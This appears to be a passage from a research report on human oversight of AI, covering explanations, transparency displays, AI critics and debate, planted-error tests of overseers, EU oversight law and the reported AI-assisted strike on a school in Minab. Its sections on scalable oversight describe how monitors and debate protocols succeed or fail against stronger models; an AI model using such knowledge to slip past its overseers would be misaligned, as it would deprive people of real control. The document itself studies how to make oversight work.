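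Newer explanations may do better than older ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw the AI's answers to law-school admission questions, either alone or with some kind of support.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
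| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both when its answer was right and when it was wrong, so they did more than make people agree with it. People's accuracy rose from 48.5% with the answer alone to 72.5% with the explanation. These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with the explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers. They may have been able to check each step of the argument against the question. But they still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

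Another option is to give people evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked factual claims with the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on the claims the AI got wrong. When people saw only search results, they did no better or worse than without help, perhaps only because they ignored the results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a more encouraging result for chatbots, in which verifiable sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and supported their reliance on right ones.

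### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Transparency in this field means that people can see directly what automation is doing and what its goals and limits are. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of automation that worked on single components, such as a controller or a safety interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action).

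In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that transparency will help with automation that acts as an agent. An AI agent working through a long task is much more like the procedure automation than like a valve controller.

Displays can also hinder the people using them. In a study by Vogl and colleagues, aviators had a higher workload and understood the situation less well when the display showed what the automation was doing and why. They were doing several tasks at once, so the extra information probably competed for their attention with everything else they had to watch.

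A display for air traffic controllers worked much better. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. Its advice was perfect for several rounds, but then it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side, and the aid's error lowered their success rate much less than it lowered the others'.

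The difference may lie in what the displays showed. The controllers saw the raw data behind the advice, including the other aircraft, so they could recognise a bad recommendation without understanding how the aid had reached it. The army aviators saw the automation's own state and reasons. If this explanation is right, someone overseeing a coding agent would gain more from seeing which database records are about to change than from reading the agent's account of its plan. No experiment has compared the two kinds of display directly, and the two groups' tasks also differed in many other ways.

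### A second AI as critic

When work is too long or difficult for a person to check alone, even with a good display, a second AI can look for faults in the first one's output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained language models at OpenAI to point out problems in code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

Contractors who worked with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The contractors therefore helped mainly by rejecting the critic's false alarms, which is useful, but they found few of the bugs it had missed.

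Later critics have had similar strengths and weaknesses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26. People valued the AI reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers missed, but complained that the reviews were long, dwelt on trivia and sometimes misread the paper. The way a tool presents possible faults also matters. In *ExCritique* (2026), people found more faulty AI explanations with a visual tool for comparing them than with a simpler one.

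In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a person who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it once the opposing AI points it out. Results have been mixed. In *Confirmation bias*, AI-written arguments for both answers did not reliably make people more accurate, although the experiment used a GPT-3.5 model, now very old. The fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* did no better or worse with a debate than without one.

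More recent results are better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges answered both before and after a debate, which separated the debate's effect from what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

AI can also do the judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. These results might lead an organisation interested only in accuracy to leave people out, but the weaker AI judges in the 2026 experiment did not correct their mistakes through debate as people did, which is a reason for caution.

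According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight game, and in all of them oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. For a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen, debate succeeded most often. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), notes that simple debate assumes both AIs will really argue against each other. Two AIs with the same false belief may have nothing to argue about.

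AI critics also make people dependent on them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. One wrote that several criticisms seemed reasonable, but admitted to not being an expert in the analysis. Someone in that position can't tell a sound criticism from a merely plausible one, and is even less likely to notice a flaw the AI missed.

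A shared critic can also make several people's judgements less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, and the four people may have agreed more closely because the critique was informative. But if the critique missed a serious flaw, all four would probably have missed it too.

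Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a critic misses 30 of them because it learned the same mistakes. It flags 80% of the other 70. A person who reads everything without a critic recognises 30% of each kind of error, and a person who checks the critic's flags confirms 90% of the real errors it flagged.

| How the person works | Caught of the 70 errors the critic can see | Caught of the 30 shared errors | Total |
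|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, without a critic | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Checks only what the critic flags | About 50 | 0 | About 50 |
| Checks the flags and reads everything else | About 55 | 9 | About 64 |

The critic helps a great deal if the person keeps reading. If the person stops, they still catch more errors in total than they would without a critic, but they catch none of the shared errors. If each shared error did ten times as much harm as any other error, the harm from uncaught errors would then rise from 259 units without a critic to about 320 with one. People may well stop reading. In Skitka's flight simulation, students missed many events that their aid failed to announce.

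How much two AIs' errors overlap therefore matters as much as how accurate each AI is. Bansal and colleagues similarly argue that a person and an AI correct each other best when they make different mistakes. A developer could look for a critic with different training data or different tools, such as one that runs the code instead of reading it, and then plant errors to measure how often both AIs miss the same ones.

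### Keeping the skill alive

The obvious remedy for deskilling is to have people do some of the work without AI on a regular schedule. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* states that studies have shown changing the amount of automation maintains skills. But it cites a single list of studies for four benefits, and one of those studies, the 1996 engine experiment, tested how well people monitored automation, not how well they could do the work without it.

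In the colonoscopy studies, the Polish clinics and the Japanese hospital both combined work with and without AI, but detection without AI fell only at the Polish clinics. Neither study was designed to test a schedule for combining the two.

Periods of unaided work worsen results whenever the AI improves them. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 36% of patients with AI and 30% without it. If they work without AI on one day in ten, the overall rate falls to 35.4%, so six patients in every 1,000 have an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this harm and take only staff time. O'Hara and Higgins recommend simulator training that includes automation failures, which also lets people practise the skill in the situation where they would need it.

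Designers can also leave part of the job with the person permanently. Manzey and colleagues found some evidence in their spacecraft experiment that students lost skill, but only with the aid that carried out repairs for them. They concluded that a medium level of automation is better where people must keep their manual skills. The experiment was short, so it provides little evidence about skills that fade over years.

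A hospital group could find out how much unaided work is enough by randomly assigning doctors to work without AI on none, a tenth or a third of their days, and testing them all after a year. The same trial could show whether doctors need real cases or do just as well with recorded ones.

### What could survive in a partnership

Many of these designs depend on the person and the AI doing separate work. In a symbiotic system, where the AI helps form the person's judgement, some of these designs would end the partnership.

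| Design | What it needs | Could it survive close coupling? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | A time when the AI is silent | Only if the person switches it off for a while |
| Questions about the AI's assumptions | A pause in shared work | Yes, but the person may share the assumptions |
| Explanations that are cheap to check | Something outside the pair to check them against | Yes, if the person can reach it without the AI's selection |
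| A second AI as critic | An AI with different blind spots | Yes, but it adds another source of influence |
| Scheduled unaided work | Regular time without the AI | As a break from the partnership |

Of these safeguards, having the person decide before seeing the AI's answer is the hardest to keep. A manager who writes a job reference with an AI could note "reliable, but misses deadlines" before opening the assistant, then compare the draft with the note. This works only if the manager's opinion was independent of the AI. If the AI had selected which of the employee's past reports to show, the note could already contain the AI's error. Deciding first might be even harder with an implant that steers attention, since the user would have to switch it off and may not know what they would have noticed without it.

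An AI could instead adapt to what its user can judge. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, gave language models a profile of the user's strong and weak subjects and told them to intervene more in the weak ones, for example by disclosing uncertainty. A model given a language-technology expert's profile intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal questions. Given a literature expert's profile, it intervened on all 30 computing questions and on none of the 30 humanities questions.

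This would let the user and the AI keep working without interruption, and it doesn't depend on users recognising their own limits in the moment. But Yang and Ma tested only whether the models followed the profile, not whether anyone caught more errors. A warning also gives the user no new way to judge the answer. A literature professor who learns that an AI is unsure about some code still has to find someone who can read it.

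A person could also decide before seeing the AI's answer in only the cases that matter most. Suppose a person adopts 70% of an AI's wrong answers when they work together, but 35% when the person decides first. Deciding first on a random tenth of cases would reduce the overall share of wrong answers adopted only to 66.5%. If the person could pick out a tenth of cases that contained half of the AI's errors, the share would fall to 52.5%. The person would have to choose those cases without relying on the AI to identify them.

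## Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

An organisation that adopts designs like these still has to check whether its overseers catch errors. Nominal oversight looks much like real oversight from outside, because both leave approvals on file and give a person a stop button. To tell them apart, the organisation has to be clear about what an overseer needs and then run a test.

### Four conditions

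*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert the harm, and the person knows about that action, can carry it out and wants to.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
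| Causal power | A way to change what the system does, or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the possible remedies | A doctor cannot tell when a diagnosis is wrong |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and follow through, which includes staying attentive | Watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
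| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | A manager who should prevent unfair hiring is also under orders to invite only the top-ranked candidates |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, such as an objection that nobody considers. They distinguish this from an option that is real but unattractive, like halting a whole production line. Unattractive options can still reduce the share of errors people catch. For example, if staff have to file a report every time they overrule the system, some will let a doubtful output through to avoid the paperwork.

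The conditions are a good checklist of reasons oversight fails, but they can't show that it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the setting. Epistemic access also comes close to meaning that the person can recognise the error, which nobody can establish from a job description. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how often overseers detect wrong outputs and override them.

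### What an override rate can show

Many organisations already record how often staff overrule a system. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and *F* the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides by mistake, then

override rate = pH + (1 − p)F

One number cannot determine three unknowns, so very different overseers can have the same override rate.

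| | Good system, attentive overseer | Poor system, inattentive overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 9 | 5 |
| Right decisions overridden | 1 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 5% |

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests has the same problem. A high override rate is no more reassuring, because it could come from an overseer who distrusts everything.

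An override rate becomes useful when someone has measured the AI's error rate separately. Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of errors that overseers caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If an audit finds that 10% of the AI's decisions were wrong and staff overrode only 1%, they caught at most a tenth of the errors.

### Planting errors

A more direct method is to put known errors among the ordinary work and count how many the overseer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener should respond as if the weapon were there. The software then reveals the test and records whether the screener spotted the weapon.

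A bank could likewise plant errors in AI loan recommendations to see whether staff catch them, as long as it withdrew the errors before they affected any customer. It should also record how often staff reject sound recommendations, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

The test needs many planted errors to give a precise result. If an overseer catches 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Narrowing that range to five points either side of the estimate would take about 370 planted errors, so an employer will usually get a more precise estimate for a team than for one person.

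A team can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors it missed. Suppose it catches 60% of the planted errors and 12 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, there were about 20 real errors, and the team missed about eight. If real errors are half as likely to be spotted as planted ones, there were about 40, and the team missed about 28.

That assumption is the main weakness of the method, because obvious mistakes are the easiest to invent. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of the wrong digits but only 31% of the figures that broke a rule, so a test that used only wrong digits would have missed their weakness on the second kind of error. Reusing the system's own past mistakes makes a test more realistic, but it leaves out any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed. The planted errors should also include omissions, such as a summary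 that leaves out the one document that matters.

Testing overseers with too many planted errors makes them look better than they are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An overseer who normally sees one error in 200 decisions may therefore catch a much larger share of errors during a test week in which one decision in ten is wrong.

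Employers can also use this effect. If a system makes five errors in 1,000 decisions and the employer permanently adds 20 more, staff will meet an error about once in 40 decisions instead of once in 200. They have more reason to keep looking, and the test then measures how they perform under their normal working conditions. The benefit will probably fade if the employer stops planting errors, or if staff learn to recognise the planted ones.

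### Review times and unaided tests

Review times can show that nobody read the material. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to study a patient's file, even if the rejections were correct. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests.

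Slower reviews are harder to interpret, because a person may have a file open while talking on the phone. It helps to compare review time with the difficulty of the case. Someone who spends 40 seconds on both a simple case and a complicated one is probably not adjusting to the difficulty. But experts may recognise some hard cases quickly, so similar review times are a reason to run a planted-error test, not a substitute for one.

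Testing people without the AI, as proposed for the cognitive integrity threshold, shows whether they know enough to judge its work. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the whole job without the AI. Some work is easier to check than to do, so this standard would fail some people who can oversee it well. It would also pass an expert who has the skill but has stopped checking the AI's work.

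Combining the tests helps to identify why oversight is failing. An overseer who misses a planted error during ordinary work, but finds it when told that the file contains one, has the knowledge and either isn't looking or is deferring to the system. One who can't find it even then needs training or better information. If the overseer reports the error and the system goes ahead anyway, the overseer lacks causal power. An organisation can test for this by having staff override a decision and checking that the override takes effect.

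### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

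Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In Skitka's flight simulation, telling students that they had to verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference to how many wrong ones they followed. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty on providers to enable this awareness is hard to enforce, and that concentrating on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a warning in the manual does not give a clerk with 20 seconds per case any more time to check.

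Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

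Most systems in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets the Commission limit requirements, including Article 14, for some products covered by other EU laws that give equal protection. It states that employers do not have to guarantee any particular level of AI literacy among their staff.

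When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, untrained reviewers accepted 21% of the false matches that passed a strict threshold. Two such reviewers would both accept about 4% if their errors were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because some strangers look alike to almost everyone. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

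Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer decides. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators expect the reviewer to be allowed to overturn the computer's decision and to know enough to take all the relevant facts into account. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even if a person makes the final choice.

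The wording of Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objected to a European Commission proposal that would alter this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the proposed change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on the wider package in October, but the package is not yet law.

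Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. Checking that a stop button exists is far easier for a regulator than checking whether its user would know when to press it.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems by giving a false sense of security. Agencies and the companies that supply them can then blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

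Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

An experiment with the kind of professionals who would do this work supports Green's first claim. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The participants were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

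In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that intentions were part of the problem. Discrimination may also be nearly impossible to recognise one case at a time. A recommendation to hire one man over one woman may be sound, and the bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. Langer and colleagues likewise distinguish errors in matching individual applicants to jobs from risks that appear only in the aggregate. An employer needs someone to check the system's overall record for these aggregate risks.

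*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also provides evidence that overseers can catch errors in real work. It studied staff at a US child-welfare hotline who saw a computer's risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, which accidentally created a planted-error test. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information they had about the family.

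Sterz and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed and that dismissing oversight altogether would be a mistake. Even a weak overseer may help some people. If a system wrongly refuses 100 benefit claims and a clerk catches 20, then 20 families get money they would otherwise have lost.

Green's second claim depends on whether the agency would have adopted the system without the clerk. Suppose its staff used to wrongly refuse 50 claims, and the new system leads to 80 wrongful refusals even after the clerk's review. If the agency adopted the system only because a human would review its decisions, 30 more families have gone without money because of the promise of oversight. If the agency would have adopted it anyway, the clerk has spared 20 families a wrongful refusal. The evidence that people miss errors is much stronger than the evidence on how often the promise of oversight persuades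 agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject.

The best course is probably to keep the requirement but stop treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. Green's demand for evidence in advance and the World Economic Forum article's call for a "demonstrated ability to override" both support this, and planted-error tests could supply much of the evidence. If an agency's staff caught only a fifth of the planted errors, the agency would then have to justify the system on the assumption that reviewers miss four fifths of its errors.

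### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisations behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

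One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and they received much of the blame.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions help us decide when such blame is unfair. They hold that someone is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who could not have known about an error, or could not have stopped it, does not meet these conditions, even if they signed the approval.

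Overseers seem to sense this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash than those who had one. A court or an angry public may see the overseers' part differently.

The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had a confusing GPS display, but he also told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not. He could have told the truth, and he had every reason to know that it mattered. An investigator has to ask what each person could have known and done, and may find both the operator and the designer at fault.

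### The strike on a school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

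Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

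Each of the three reported causes would be a different failure of oversight. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who checked the target against the same records would have found that everything matched, much as the Royal Majesty's officers did when they plotted positions from the faulty GPS. People working without AI could have made the same mistake. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, a person had recognised the danger but lacked the power to stop the strike. If the reviewers relied too heavily on the system, they trusted it instead of looking at the available evidence.

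Palantir's statement is consistent with all three, because software can work as its makers intended while people trust it too much or give it old data. We can learn even less from Amodei's remark about the quality of oversight, since a human decision can be anything from a careful judgement to a click.

We also can't tell from the pace of the strikes whether the oversight was real. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per target, and officers may have reviewed many of the targets days or months before.

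The officer who approved the target could also become a moral crumple zone, wrongly taking the blame for a system that gave no sign of the school. But blaming "the AI" could protect commanders who went ahead despite a warning. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to establish when anyone last updated the building's record, who received the warnings, what the approving officer saw, and how long that officer had to object.
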